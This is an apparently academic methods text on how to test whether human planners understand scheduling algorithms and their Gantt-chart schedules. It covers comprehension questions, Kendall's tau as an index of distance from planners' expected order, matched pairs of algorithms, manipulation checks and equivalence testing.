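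Piltaver and colleagues tested both data-mining experts and students. The hardest task was to find an unusual property of a class, for example that some birds cannot fly. Experts got 89% of these questions right and students 64%, but the two groups did equally well at checking whether a tree agreed with a statement. Depending on the question, a test on students could therefore seriously underestimate what experienced planners understand, or get it about right.

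The format of the algorithm also affects the score. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) compared decision tables, trees and written rules in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*. They asked business students with no experience of these formats to classify cases, check statements and judge whether two models were equivalent, and measured accuracy, time and confidence. According to Piltaver and colleagues' summaries, the students answered faster, more accurately and more confidently with tables. Larger models reduced accuracy and confidence, and questions about a model's logic were considerably harder than classifying a case.

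The Slovenian study, in contrast, found trees much easier than tables. The tables in the study by Huysmans and colleagues had exactly one entry that applied to each case, while the Slovenian tables condensed the rules using ranges and wildcards. Neither result justifies a general ranking of tables and trees.

Vizjak Pavšič and colleagues also found a large drop in scores on one of the three-dimensional graphs, whose vertical axis increased downwards, against the usual convention. Scores did not drop in this way on a simpler graph with the same reversed axis, and the harder graph also used inconsistent scales, so the axis may not have been the only cause. Still, a confusing picture of an algorithm can lower scores on a test of it, so experimenters comparing two algorithms should describe both in the same format and with equal care.

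### Why self-ratings are not enough

Asking people whether they understand the algorithm is much quicker than testing them. Cheng and colleagues also did this, using a single statement that participants rated from 1 to 7. Both the interactive and the white-box interfaces raised test scores. The interactive interfaces also raised self-ratings, but there was no evidence that the white-box ones did. Cheng and colleagues suggest that seeing the inner workings may have made people more aware of the algorithm's complexity, or that the extra mental work may have lowered their confidence.

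Self-ratings alone would also have led an experimenter to the wrong conclusions about two groups. People who described themselves as more technically literate rated their understanding higher but did not score significantly higher on the questions. People with a bachelor's degree scored about one question higher but did not rate their understanding higher.

Some evidence supports the use of ratings. In the Slovenian study, people's ratings of how comprehensible their format was had a correlation of 0.57 with their total scores, and Vizjak Pavšič and colleagues concluded that such ratings predict understanding fairly well. However, participants gave the ratings at the end of a test of about 45 minutes, when they already had a good idea of how they were doing. Even then, the ratings accounted for only about a third of the variation in scores. Piltaver and colleagues found that people's difficulty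 ratings for each question closely followed the time they took to answer it. People seem to be better at judging how hard a question they have just answered was than whether they understand an algorithm as a whole.

Longer questionnaires are not necessarily better. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* uses the popular Explanation Satisfaction Scale only as a secondary, exploratory measure, because nobody has properly validated it. A general rating also doesn't show which level of understanding is missing. A planner who can describe the search but not predict it might reasonably agree or disagree with "I understand the algorithm". Ratings are most useful alongside test questions, because comparing the two can identify planners who are confident but wrong.

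Measuring trust does not test understanding either. Average trust in the admissions algorithm was about the same in all five groups, even though their understanding differed. Some participants said they were uneasy about a machine making such a decision at all, which a better explanation would not change. Individuals' trust can also change while the average stays the same. In *Keeping Designers in the Loop*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2020) gave people interactive displays of the trade-offs in algorithms that predict reoffending. Almost half changed how much they said they trusted prediction algorithms, with some reporting more trust and others less.

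The test itself can affect trust. Several participants in Cheng and colleagues' study said the unnamed attributes made them suspicious of the algorithm. Questions about ignored constraints could also make planners suspicious, and planners also learn from them where to look for mistakes. If the planners will repair schedules in the same experiment, it is safer to ask these questions after the repairs.

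## Testing whether people understand the result

To test result comprehensibility, the experimenter shows people one schedule on one display without mentioning how the machine produced the schedule. Result comprehensibility depends on what the display leads people to expect, so the experimenter first has to find out what experienced planners expect.

### Finding out what planners expect

The most direct way to find the conventions planners follow is to give experienced planners a list of jobs and ask each to build a schedule by hand. If nearly all of them put the most urgent job furthest left, that is one convention. They may also keep similar jobs together or leave a gap before a risky one. Another way is to show planners several finished schedules for the same jobs and ask them to rank the schedules from most to least normal-looking. Ranking can reveal conventions that planners recognise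 but would not think to mention.

NASA researchers have studied how people build schedules because astronauts on long missions will have to plan more of their own time. For *Exploring Self-Scheduling Strategies and Heuristics in Novice Schedulers* (2023), Karasinski, Shyr and colleagues first asked nine people, mostly nursing and human-factors students, to think aloud as they scheduled. They identified seven common strategies, and preferences varied widely. These strategies concern the order in which people place activities, which can differ from the order in which the activities run. For example, someone might place the most constrained activity first but schedule it for Thursday. The experimenter therefore needs to examine the finished schedules as well as the log of actions.

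Habits can also change during the session. In a second experiment, with 31 participants, the researchers told people to place high-priority activities first, then medium, then low. Among those building a schedule from scratch, adherence to this order fell from about 75% to about 50%. More of them learned to place constrained activities before unconstrained ones at the high and medium priority levels, up from about 30% to between 60% and 70%. Experienced planners may have more settled habits than these novices, but it is still worth asking about expectations before and after the test.

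Students are a poor substitute for planners at this stage. *The nature of expertise in industrial scheduling* compares twelve novices and six experts who scheduled and then rescheduled manufacturing orders on a Gantt chart while talking through what they were doing. The experts relied more on what was visible on the chart, and the novices kept more of the constraints in their heads.

Planners may also disagree with one another, in which case it makes more sense to test each group against its own expected order than to pool their rankings. Suppose four of six planners build the five-job schedule in due-date order, 1-2-3-4-5, and the other two run the longest jobs first, 3-1-4-2-5. Averaging each job's position gives 1-3-2-4-5, which nobody built. Kendall's W, a common measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1, is 0.78, which looks like good agreement even though the planners are split into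 two groups. There are better ways to pool rankings than averaging. *A Cognitive Model for Aggregating People's Rankings* (Lee, Steyvers and Miller, 2014) describes a statistical model that also estimates who is more expert, and it performed well on 23 data sets. But those tasks involved general knowledge and prediction, where there is a right answer to recover. Here the aim is to find out what each planner expects, so there is no shared right answer.

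### What a Gantt chart shows and hides

A Gantt chart shows durations but not due dates. Guerin points out that the planner can also infer precedence, meaning which operations must come before others. In his example, three orders pass through two machines, and each order's bar on machine 1 comes before its bar on machine 2. The planner concludes that the work must follow that sequence, although the chart would look the same if the sequence were a free choice.

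The planner can't infer due dates in the same way. An order that finishes at time *t* might be due at *t* + 1, and the chart would look no different.

Changing the display can reveal a hidden constraint. Guerin describes a university timetable arranged by student group, in which a lecturer who is unavailable on Wednesdays never teaches that day. No cell in the timetable shows this constraint, but a separate timetable for the lecturer could. No single display could show every constraint, though. Guerin cites field studies by McKay, Safayeni and Buzacott that collected some 200 constraints on manufacturing schedules, including the weather and the mood of the workers.

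A tidy chart is therefore easy to misread. Suppose the customer for job 4 in the five-job example moves the due time from hour 14 to hour 11. Job 4 is now more urgent than job 3 and finishes an hour late, but the chart for 1-2-3-4-5 does not change. A planner who reads left-to-right position as urgency will think job 3 is more urgent.

The experimenter has to decide whether to put a list of due times beside the chart. With the list, questions about lateness test whether planners can combine the two sources. Without the list, the correct answer to "Is any job late?" is "I can't tell from the chart." Including this answer as an option will identify planners who draw conclusions the chart doesn't support.

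### Reading questions

Reading questions ask for facts about the schedule on the screen. *A Literature-based Visualization Task Taxonomy for Gantt Charts* (2024) is useful for ideas because it lists 29 low-level tasks that researchers have described people doing with Gantt charts. Its literature search also covered charts of how computer programs run, so not all the tasks will suit a factory.

The table gives four questions about the five-job example for planners who also have the list of due times. In the last two questions, the machine stops for two hours at the end of hour 5, and an interrupted job resumes where it left off.

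| Question | 1-2-3-4-5 | 3-1-2-4-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Which job finishes with least time to spare? | Jobs 4 and 5, with 2 hours each | Job 2, with none |
| How long could the first job be delayed before any job is late? | 2 hours | Not at all |
| Which jobs finish later because of the stoppage? | 3, 4 and 5 | 1, 2, 4 and 5 |
| Which jobs are then late? | None | 1 and 2 |

The second question tests whether people look at more than one bar at a time. In 3-1-2-4-5, any delay to job 3 also delays job 2, which has no time to spare. People who look only at job 3 may answer "8 hours" because it finishes eight hours before it is due.

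Novices seem to find this kind of question especially hard. During the NASA research on scheduling, Shyr, Edwards and colleagues (2021), in *The Path to Crew Autonomy*, tested situation awareness, which is roughly a person's grasp of what is going on in a task. The novices had a weaker grasp of constraints that depended on more than one activity. Shyr and colleagues asked their questions after each trial to avoid interrupting it. A pure reading test has no other task to interrupt, so the chart can stay on the screen and the answers need not depend on memory.

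Scoring is mostly the same as in a test of the algorithm, including the correction for guessing, but missing answers need their own rule. *Design and Evaluation of Scalable Representations of Communication in Gantt Charts* (2021), a chart-reading study, divides correct answers by the number of answers recorded, not the number of questions, because the software sometimes failed to log a response. This is fair when the software is at fault. But if planners can skip questions, it rewards them for skipping the hard ones, so a skipped question should count as wrong.

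Answer times are useful here too, because a planner who has the list of due times can work out the spare time in either order but may need longer when the order is unfamiliar. The comparison of times should include only correct answers, since a quick wrong answer doesn't show comprehension.

### Finding a fault

In a fault-location test, the experimenter tells planners that the schedule contains one fault and asks them to point to it. This measures whether they can find the fault when they look for it. To test for complacency, meaning whether planners would look without a warning, the experimenter must include faults without announcing them.

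Faults differ in what a planner must know to spot them. Anyone can see two overlapping bars on one machine, but spotting a bar of the wrong length requires knowing the job's duration, and spotting a late job requires knowing its due time. In the order 1-2-4-5-3, job 3 finishes at hour 14, two hours late. A planner who expects due-date order will probably suspect job 3 immediately because it is out of place. Job 4 was also late in the tidy chart above, but nothing there looked out of place. A test should include both faults that look out of place and faults that don't, or it will mostly measure how well planners spot broken conventions.

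Automatic warnings have to be off during a fault-location test. Playbook, the scheduling software in the NASA studies, puts a red outline around any activity that breaks a constraint. With that feature on, the test would show little more than whether people can see the outline.

### Rebuilding the schedule from memory

The experimenter can also show planners a schedule for a few seconds, remove it and have them rebuild it. The idea comes from research on chess. *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill* summarises the theory of Simon and Chase, in which experts have the same short-term memory capacity as novices but fill it with larger chunks (familiar groups of pieces). Experts recall positions from real games much better than novices do, but this large advantage disappears when the pieces are rearranged at random.

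By the same reasoning, planners should be better at rebuilding a schedule from memory when it follows the conventions they know. Twenty jobs would suit this test better than five, because short-term memory can hold about seven items even without grouping.

However, good recall does not prove comprehension. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, combined studies from several fields and found that expertise correlated moderately with recall even of random material. One explanation is that random material contains a few small familiar patterns by chance. An expert may therefore remember a strange schedule better than a novice does, even if both find it equally strange. It is safer to compare each planner's recall of conventional schedules with their recall of unconventional ones.

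Guessing is a bigger problem, because a planner who knows the due times but remembers nothing of the chart can reproduce 1-2-3-4-5 perfectly by listing the jobs in order of due time. To detect this, the experimenter can include schedules with a single departure from that order. A planner who rebuilds 2-1-3-4-5 as 1-2-3-4-5 has probably remembered the convention rather than the schedule.

### Measuring distance from the expected order

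It helps to have a number for how far a schedule departs from what planners expect. Kendall's tau does this by comparing two orders pair by pair. *MEOWA-KTC*, a paper on measuring the distance between rankings, gives the usual definition, the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in reverse order, divided by the number of all pairs. When there are no ties, this is the same as

τ = 1 − 2*D* / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2)

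where *D* is the number of reversed pairs and *n* the number of jobs. Five jobs make ten pairs. Against due-date order, 3-1-2-4-5 has two reversed pairs, because job 3 comes before jobs 1 and 2, so τ = 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. The order 2-1-3-4-5 has one reversed pair and a tau of 0.8. Identical orders score 1 and exactly opposite orders −1.

Papers use Kendall's name for different quantities, so a report should state its formula. *Enabling multi-level relevance feedback on PubMed by integrating rank learning into DBMS* gives tau as 0.7 for an example with seven pairs in agreement and three reversed. That is the share of pairs that agree, and the usual formula gives 0.4. *An empirical appraisal of eLife's assessment vocabulary*, a study of how readers rank the phrases a journal uses to grade papers, reports a normalised Kendall's tau distance, which is the share of reversed pairs. For the ranking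 3-1-2-4-5, the first paper's measure gives 0.8 and the second's gives 0.2.

The journal study also illustrates why a graded measure is useful. Its 301 participants often departed from the journal's intended ranking, but typically by only one or two pairs. A count of perfect matches would not have shown how small most of the departures were.

The experimenter has to get the expected order from the planners. The schedule 3-1-2-4-5 has one reversed pair compared with the order the two planners built, 3-1-4-2-5, which gives a tau of 0.8. Due-date order has three reversed pairs and a tau of 0.4. If planners would accept several orders, the experimenter can measure the schedule's distance to the nearest one. A planner who expects only that no job will be late accepts 3-1-2-4-5, so its tau is 1.

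### Checking the index against people's answers

Tau measures how closely two orders agree, so it can be high even when nobody understands the result. It also gives every reversed pair the same weight. Compared with 1-2-3-4-5, the orders 2-1-3-4-5 and 1-2-3-5-4 both score 0.8, but planners may be more disturbed by a swap at the left edge of the chart, where they expect to see the most urgent work. Tau also doesn't measure gaps, colours or anything else that planners read in a display. Experimenters can use it as a proxy for comprehension only after comparing it with what people say and do.

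In *Explicablility as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (2016), people mark each action in a robot's plan as expected or not, and the plan's score is the share of expected actions. A regression then predicts these scores from three measures of the distance between the robot's plan and the nearest plan that people expect. A planner could mark the jobs in a schedule in the same way. A planner who finds only job 3 out of place in 3-1-2-4-5 gives the schedule a score of 0.8, and one who also objects to jobs 1 and 2 gives it 0.4. Kendall's tau between this schedule and the expected order, 1-2-3-4-5, is 0.6 in both cases.

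The experimenter can use a few dozen schedules that cover a wide range of tau to test whether the index predicts these marks, as well as accuracy and answer times on the reading questions. The test should include schedules that weren't used to fit the regression. If planners read schedules with a tau of 0.6 as quickly and accurately as those with a tau of 1, then a departure of that size doesn't matter to them. If tau predicts little, the experimenter should drop it and use the planners' answers directly.

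Even a successful index is an approximation. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* points out that researchers never know which plan a person is comparing the robot's behaviour with, so they use the nearest expected plan as a substitute.

### Separating comprehensibility from difficulty

Planners may answer slowly because the schedule is hard to understand or because the scheduling problem itself is hard. *Towards a Characterization of Scheduling Task Complexity*, by Karasinski, Bresina and colleagues, describes a NASA experiment with 31 novice planners that shows how much the problem can matter. One group filled the free time in a partly completed schedule, while the other had to fit new high-priority activities into a full schedule by moving or removing others.

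Everyone did a baseline problem without constraints and eight problems with one type of constraint each. The constraints limited the time of day for an activity, required a resource such as a communication link, prevented other activities from using the same piece of equipment at the same time, or set the order of two activities. They applied to either 33% or 66% of the activities. The researchers ranked the nine problems by a difficulty score. Half of the score came from how long people took, their constraint violations and their workload. The other half came from how much time the finished plan left unused and which activities it left out.

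They also ranked the problems by computer, using a program that built 10,000 random schedules for each problem and each task. For scheduling, the two rankings agreed fairly well, with a Kendall's tau of 0.67, calculated from the published rankings. For rescheduling, tau was −0.06, so the computer's ranking did not predict which problems people would find hard. The problem with many time-of-day constraints was the second hardest for people but the easiest for the program. The problem with many ordering constraints was the hardest for the program, but people found it fairly easy. Karasinski and colleagues think people probably rescheduled linked activities one after the other, which the program did not do.

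An experimenter comparing the comprehensibility of two schedules therefore needs people to try the repairs first, because a computed measure can't be relied on to show that the schedules are equally hard to repair. The number of constraints is a particular concern. In *Human Performance of Novice Schedulers for Complex Spaceflight Operations Timelines*, Marquez, Edwards and colleagues (2021) found that both the number and the type of constraints affected efficiency, effectiveness and workload among the 15 people who built schedules. If the unfamiliar-looking schedule also came from the more constrained problem, either the unfamiliarity or the constraints could explain a slow answer.

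Using the same jobs for both schedules removes much, but not all, of this difficulty. The stoppage in the reading questions makes two jobs late in 3-1-2-4-5 and none in 1-2-3-4-5, so the question takes more work to answer for the first order, even for a planner who finds both orders natural. A stoppage at the end of hour 9 would be fairer, because both orders would then have only jobs 4 and 5 left to run. The NASA study is also limited because none of its problems mixed different types of constraint, as real schedules do.

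### Understanding, agreement and quality

A planner can understand a schedule and still reject it. Someone who answers every question about 3-1-2-4-5 correctly may refuse to run it because job 2 has no time to spare. Another planner may approve 1-2-3-4-5 at a glance, unaware that job 4 is now due at hour 11. Using approval to measure comprehension would misjudge both planners. "Would you run this schedule?" is still worth asking, but experimenters should record the answer separately from the reading score. In the ranking exercise at the start, planners should likewise say which schedules look normal, not which they prefer.

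Whether the schedule is any good is a separate matter again, and it depends on the goal. If the goal is to have no late jobs, the original due times give these results:

| Order | Reversed pairs, out of 10 | Tau against due-date order | Late jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-2-3-4-5 | 0 | 1.0 | None |
| 2-1-3-4-5 | 1 | 0.8 | None |
| 3-1-2-4-5 | 2 | 0.6 | None |
| 1-2-4-5-3 | 2 | 0.6 | Job 3, by 2 hours |
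| 5-2-1-3-4 | 5 | 0.0 | None |

The order 5-2-1-3-4 finishes every job on time but looks almost random to a planner who expects due-date order, while 1-2-4-5-3 looks closer to what the planner expects but has a late job.

The quality of the schedules planners produce is not a good measure of their understanding either. In the NASA experiment, 194 of the 248 trials with constraints ended with all but three or four activities in the plan, even though some problems took people more time and effort than others. Planners who struggle to read a schedule may still repair it well if they have enough time.

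## Building pairs of algorithms that differ in one property

To test how one kind of comprehensibility affects operators, an experimenter needs a matched pair of conditions that differ in that property but are equal in everything else that could affect the operator. If the groups then repair schedules differently, the property is the likely cause. Randomly assigning operators to conditions makes the groups similar on average, but it doesn't remove other differences between the algorithms. If one algorithm's schedules also have more spare time, everyone in that group gets the same advantage.

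The experimenter can build a pair from two algorithms that produce the same schedules, from one search that produces different schedules, or from one algorithm that only some of the operators are told about. A larger design includes all four combinations of high or low algorithm comprehensibility with high or low result comprehensibility.

### Different algorithms, identical schedules

The due-date rule and the search by job number both produce the schedule 1-2-3-4-5 in the five-job example. An experimenter can therefore show every group that schedule and describe a different algorithm to each. If the groups behave differently, the schedule can't be the reason. This comparison would help to settle what Cegarra and Hoc meant by the cost of understanding an algorithm.

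The two algorithms must produce the same order for every set of jobs in the experiment. Numbering the jobs by due date ensures this if at least one order has no late jobs. On one machine with all the jobs ready at the start, due-date order then has no late jobs either, because swapping two neighbouring jobs into due-date order never increases the worst lateness. The search by job number will therefore choose due-date order.

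A drawback is that operators may notice the pattern. After ten schedules in due-date order, they can predict the eleventh whichever algorithm they have heard about. The algorithms would still differ in how they work and in what they would do with other inputs, so this pair is most informative when the operator's task depends on knowing these things.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, built a pair like this to predict apartment prices in New York. One model used two features, number of bathrooms and floor area, and the other used eight. They trained the small model first, then kept its weights in the large model and fitted only the six new weights. They rounded the predictions to the nearest $100,000 and chose ordinary apartments for which the rounded predictions matched.

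The researchers had more trouble matching the two models' predictions for unusual apartments, which they needed to test whether people would correct a bad prediction. No apartment in their data got the same bad prediction from both models. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, both predictions were too high but they differed, so the researchers could not compare the models fairly. They also invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two predictions for it agreed, but it had no sale price to check them against.

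Scheduling experiments can avoid this problem by putting the fault in the data. For example, if nobody enters job 4's new due time of hour 11, both algorithms still produce 1-2-3-4-5, and the experimenter knows that job 4 is an hour late.

### One search, different schedules

To test result comprehensibility, the experimenter keeps the search the same and changes how it breaks ties. In the five-job example, one version breaks ties by choosing the lowest job number, and the other by choosing the longest possible job.

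The second tie-breaking rule is harder to follow than the first, because a planner has to compare durations and needs a further rule for jobs of the same length. A neater method is to give every job a customer code and have the search take the alphabetically earliest possible code at each position. If jobs 1 to 5 have codes A to E, the result is 1-2-3-4-5. If job 3 has code A, job 1 has B and job 2 has C, while jobs 4 and 5 keep D and E, the result is 3-1-2-4-5. The experimenter can describe the search to both groups in the same words.

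The codes should appear in the list of jobs but not on the chart. If they were on the chart, the bars would read A-B-C-D-E in both conditions, and the unfamiliar schedule would look tidy too.

### The problem of spare time

The orders 1-2-3-4-5 and 3-1-2-4-5 have the same finishing time and tardiness (the hours by which jobs are late), but only 3-1-2-4-5 has a late job after a one-hour breakdown at the start. If operators made worse repairs to 3-1-2-4-5, the cause could be its unfamiliar order or its lack of spare time.

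Moving the due times of jobs 1 and 2 to hours 10 and 11 largely solves this. The due-date order stays the same, and both schedules can now absorb a two-hour breakdown. The table gives the total tardiness, in hours, if nobody changes the order after the breakdown.

| Breakdown at the start | 1-2-3-4-5, original due times | 3-1-2-4-5, original due times | 1-2-3-4-5, new due times | 3-1-2-4-5, new due times |
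|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 hours | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 hours | 2 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 hours | 5 | 11 | 5 | 7 |

If the breakdown lasts three hours, the match starts to fail even with the new due times. Jobs 4 and 5 are each an hour late in both schedules, but job 2 is also an hour late in 3-1-2-4-5.

This limits what the pair can test. After a two-hour breakdown, neither schedule needs repair, so the experimenter can only see whether operators recognise that. After a three-hour breakdown, operators have different tasks depending on their schedule. The order 1-2-3-4-5 already has the lowest possible total tardiness of 2, so an operator with that schedule should leave it alone. An operator with 3-1-2-4-5 can save an hour by moving job 3 behind jobs 1 and 2.

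A breakdown at the end of hour 9 would give both operators the same task, but the unfamiliar-looking part of the schedule would already be over and might have little effect on the repair. Longer schedules give the experimenter more options. A program can generate thousands of pairs and keep those whose schedules have the same tardiness after the breakdown and need the same number of moves to reach the best repair.

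The experimenter could also keep the original due times and compare 1-2-3-4-5 with 2-1-3-4-5. Both schedules can absorb a two-hour breakdown and have a total tardiness of 2 after a three-hour one. However, 2-1-3-4-5 is closer to due-date order than 3-1-2-4-5 is. If operators did equally well with both schedules, the experimenter would not know whether result comprehensibility had no effect or the contrast was too weak.

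### One algorithm, different disclosure

The experimenter can also keep the algorithm and the schedule the same and explain the algorithm to only some operators. *The Risk of Algorithm Transparency* (Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues, 2021) reports a preliminary study in which 541 students chose spare parts for bicycle repairs under a weight limit. All the students received the same advice from an algorithm that prioritized parts with a high chance of being needed relative to their weight, but only one group learned how the algorithm worked.

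Changing disclosure tests the effect of being told about an algorithm, while changing the algorithm tests the effect of its complexity. To see the difference, suppose that three groups of operators look for faults in the same schedules, with these invented results:

| What the operators hear about the algorithm | Faults found |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% |
| A full description of the due-date rule | 70% |
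| A full description of the search | 50% |

Describing the due-date rule raises detection by 10 percentage points and describing the search lowers it by 10, so detection is 20 points higher with the simpler algorithm when both are fully described. A factory that already uses the search and is deciding whether to explain it to its planners needs the comparison with the first group. The 20-point difference is more relevant to a factory that is choosing between the two algorithms and intends to explain the one it picks.

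One group without a description is enough for both algorithms. If operators know nothing about the algorithm and see the same schedules after the same wait, the choice of program cannot affect them, so a second group without a description would repeat the same condition.

Explaining an algorithm to people does not guarantee that they understand it. In the bicycle study, students who received the explanation rated how understandable the algorithm was at about 5.2 out of 7, compared with 5.3 among those who did not. The explanation seems instead to have lowered their opinion of the algorithm's technical competence (5.3 against 5.7) and reliability (4.6 against 5.0). If the groups then used the advice differently, better understanding would not be the obvious reason.

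### All four combinations

Testing every combination of the two properties shows whether the effect of one depends on the other. For example, an operator may need to understand the algorithm only when the schedule looks strange.

The four algorithms from the five-job example would serve, but they don't form a perfectly even set. The split rule is harder to learn than the due-date rule, so changing the schedule also changes the difficulty of the simple algorithm. With customer codes, two descriptions and two schedules are enough:

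| | Run the jobs in alphabetical order of code | Search for orders with no late job, then take the earliest possible code at each position |
|---|---|---|
| Codes follow the due times | 1-2-3-4-5 | 1-2-3-4-5 |
| Codes put job 3 first | 3-1-2-4-5 | 3-1-2-4-5 |

The schedule is the same within each row, and the description is the same within each column. The main weakness is that the alphabetical rule ignores due times, while the search rejects late jobs when it can. An operator who understands this has good reason to check the alphabetical schedules more carefully. To reduce this difference, the experimenter can truthfully tell everyone that no job was late when the program made the schedule.

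Suppose each schedule set has ten faults, and operators find these numbers on average (again invented):

| | Simple rule | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar-looking schedules | 8 | 7 |
| Unfamiliar-looking schedules | 7 | 3 |

Operators find one more fault with the simple rule than with the search when the schedules look familiar, and four more when they don't. The interaction is the difference between these two effects, which is three faults. If an experiment compared only the search with familiar-looking schedules and the simple rule with unfamiliar-looking ones, operators in both groups would find seven faults. The experimenter might conclude that neither property matters, although both do.

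The full design needs more operators, especially to measure the interaction precisely. Having each operator work in all four conditions reduces the number needed, but an operator who has learned one algorithm may carry its logic over to the next, a problem that separate groups avoid.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also used four groups, but they crossed the number of features in the model with whether participants could see its weights. This design varies both the algorithm and how much of it participants are shown, but not how well the result fits expectations.

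### Other differences between the conditions

The table lists other things besides spare time that commonly differ along with comprehensibility, and what the experimenter can do about them.

| Difference | Why it matters | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Solution quality | A better schedule leaves less to repair | Match the schedules on every goal the operator might care about |
| Error rate | Operators who have seen mistakes may check more | Use the same number and kinds of faults, in the same positions in the series |
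| Computing time | A long wait may make a program seem thorough or clumsy | Run the programs beforehand and show every schedule after the same delay |
| Length of the description | A longer text takes more time and attention | Match the number of words and the study time |
| Familiarity | Some planners may already know the rule or the type of chart | Ask about experience beforehand, spread experienced planners evenly and give everyone the same practice |
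| Learning from repeated results | Operators may work out the algorithm, or a wrong version of it, from its schedules | Keep the series short, vary the jobs and test understanding at the end as well |

Solution quality is hard to match because two schedules can tie on one goal and differ on another. The average finishing time is 8.6 hours in schedule 1-2-3-4-5 and 9.2 hours in 3-1-2-4-5, and changing the due times does not remove this difference. A planner who wants to clear work off the floor quickly would have good reason to prefer the first schedule, even if both were equally easy to understand.

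A complex algorithm usually takes longer to explain, so the effect of complexity is difficult to separate from the effect of description length. Adding irrelevant sentences to the shorter text equalises reading time but may make the explanation harder to follow. The experimenter can add a third group that receives a longer description of the simple algorithm, perhaps with an extra worked example. If that group does as well as the group with the short description, length alone probably doesn't explain worse results with the complex algorithm.

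Two algorithms matched on algorithm comprehensibility can also stop matching as operators see more results. Operators who hear the same description of the search but see different schedules may form different ideas of how it works. Those who always see schedules in due-date order may decide that the program just sorts by due time.

Experiments normally use many schedules, so the experimenter must also check that the two sets match as a whole. Researchers often run a significance test and treat a non-significant result as proof of a match. Sassenhagen and Alday (2016), in *A common misapplication of statistical inference*, found that in 58 of 86 articles in a journal on language and the brain, researchers had used such tests on properties of their materials or participants that they already knew exactly. In 47 of those articles, they concluded from a non-significant result that the groups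 were matched.

A significance test uses a sample to draw conclusions about a larger population, but the experimenter already has every schedule that the operators will see and can calculate the average spare time in each set exactly. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.6 hours, the sets differ by 0.6 hours, regardless of the test result. Sassenhagen and Alday recommend matching the materials as well as possible, reporting the remaining differences and including them in the statistical model of the results. The experimenter should choose these variables in advance, because trying different combinations until the result looks good would bias the analysis.

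### Checking both properties

Some manipulations need no check. *Standards for Experimental Research* (2021) gives the example of an experiment on message length in which one message has twice as many words as another. The lengths differ whether or not readers notice. The order of the bars on a Gantt chart also needs no check, but comprehensibility depends on the operator, so the experimenter has to measure it.

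A matched pair needs a manipulation check on each property. Every group answers both the questions about the algorithm and the reading questions about the schedule. If the experimenter meant to change only algorithm comprehensibility, scores on the algorithm questions should differ clearly between groups, and scores on the reading questions should be nearly the same.

The second test is still needed when both groups see the same chart, because knowing an algorithm can change what a person expects to see. A planner who has learned the split rule may find 3-1-2-4-5 less strange than one who has only heard about the search. In that case the experimenter has changed both properties, even though the chart is the same.

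Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested comprehension by asking people to guess the model's prediction for each new apartment before they saw the prediction. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed most accurately. Those who saw the weights of the eight-feature model made larger errors on average than the other groups, including the groups that saw no weights. An experimenter who assumed that visible weights make a model easier to understand would have wrongly labelled the eight-feature model as more comprehensible with its weights shown.

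A successful manipulation check does not rule out other explanations. In their main experiment, Haubitz and colleagues gave everyone the same demand forecasts and attributed them to a simple average, a neural network or an unexplained algorithm. (The published version is Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues (2022), *The risk of algorithm transparency*.) As intended, people rated their own understanding highest for the average (6.4 out of 7), lower for the neural network (4.6) and lowest for the unexplained algorithm (3.7). But they also rated the same advice as more valuable when it was attributed to the neural network (5.5) than to the average (4.9), so these two algorithms differed in perceived quality as well as in comprehensibility.

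Perdue and Summers (1986), in *Checking the success of manipulations in marketing experiments*, reviewed 34 experiments and found that most researchers knew about manipulation checks, but few systematically looked for other things their manipulations might have changed. Fayant, Sigall and colleagues, in *On the Limitations of Manipulation Checks*, argue that these checks provide little evidence of whether a manipulation is valid, except in rare cases such as pilot testing.

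A pilot is a good place to do most of the checking of a pair of algorithms, using operators from the same population who will not take part in the main experiment. They can answer detailed questions about the algorithm and the schedule, and rate the algorithm's quality, without affecting the repairs in the main experiment. If something is wrong, the experimenter can still change the pair. A shorter check after the repairs in the main experiment would show whether the difference lasted.

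The main analysis should include every operator, even those who fail the check. *To be or not to be in the sample?* (2020), an article on accounting experiments, reports a warning that excluding participants who fail endangers the randomisation. In a comparison of algorithms, more operators will probably fail the check on the search than the check on the due-date rule. Removing them would leave the search group with an unusually large share of quick learners, and the groups would no longer be comparable.

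### Why a non-significant difference is not enough

The two groups will rarely have exactly equal scores on the property that should stay the same. The experimenter then has to show that the difference is too small to matter, and an ordinary significance test can't do this. A non-significant result means only that the data would not be surprising if there were no difference. The same data may also be unsurprising if there is a large difference, especially in a small sample.

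An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes a common version, the two one-sided tests procedure. The experimenter first chooses the smallest difference that would matter, Δ, then tests whether the true difference is above −Δ and whether it is below Δ:

t_L = (M₁ − M₂ + Δ) / SE

t_U = (M₁ − M₂ − Δ) / SE

M₁ and M₂ are the average scores, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. The scores are equivalent, for practical purposes, if t_L is significantly above zero and t_U is significantly below it. At the usual 5% level, both conditions hold when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −Δ and Δ.

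Suppose two groups hear about different algorithms and take the same reading test of 20 questions. Their averages are 15.0 and 14.4, the standard deviation in each group is 3, and the experimenter has decided that a difference of 1.5 questions would matter. The conclusion depends on the size of the groups:

| People per group | p-value of the ordinary test | 90% interval for the difference | Equivalent within 1.5 questions? |
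|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.53 | −1.0 to 2.2 | Not shown |
| 100 | 0.16 | −0.1 to 1.3 | Yes |
| 400 | 0.005 | 0.3 to 0.9 | Yes |

With 20 people per group, the ordinary test finds no significant difference, but the true difference could easily be two questions. With 400 per group, the test is highly significant, even though the difference is clearly too small to matter. An experimenter who relied on this test would reject the pair with the strongest evidence that its algorithms match and accept the pair with the weakest.

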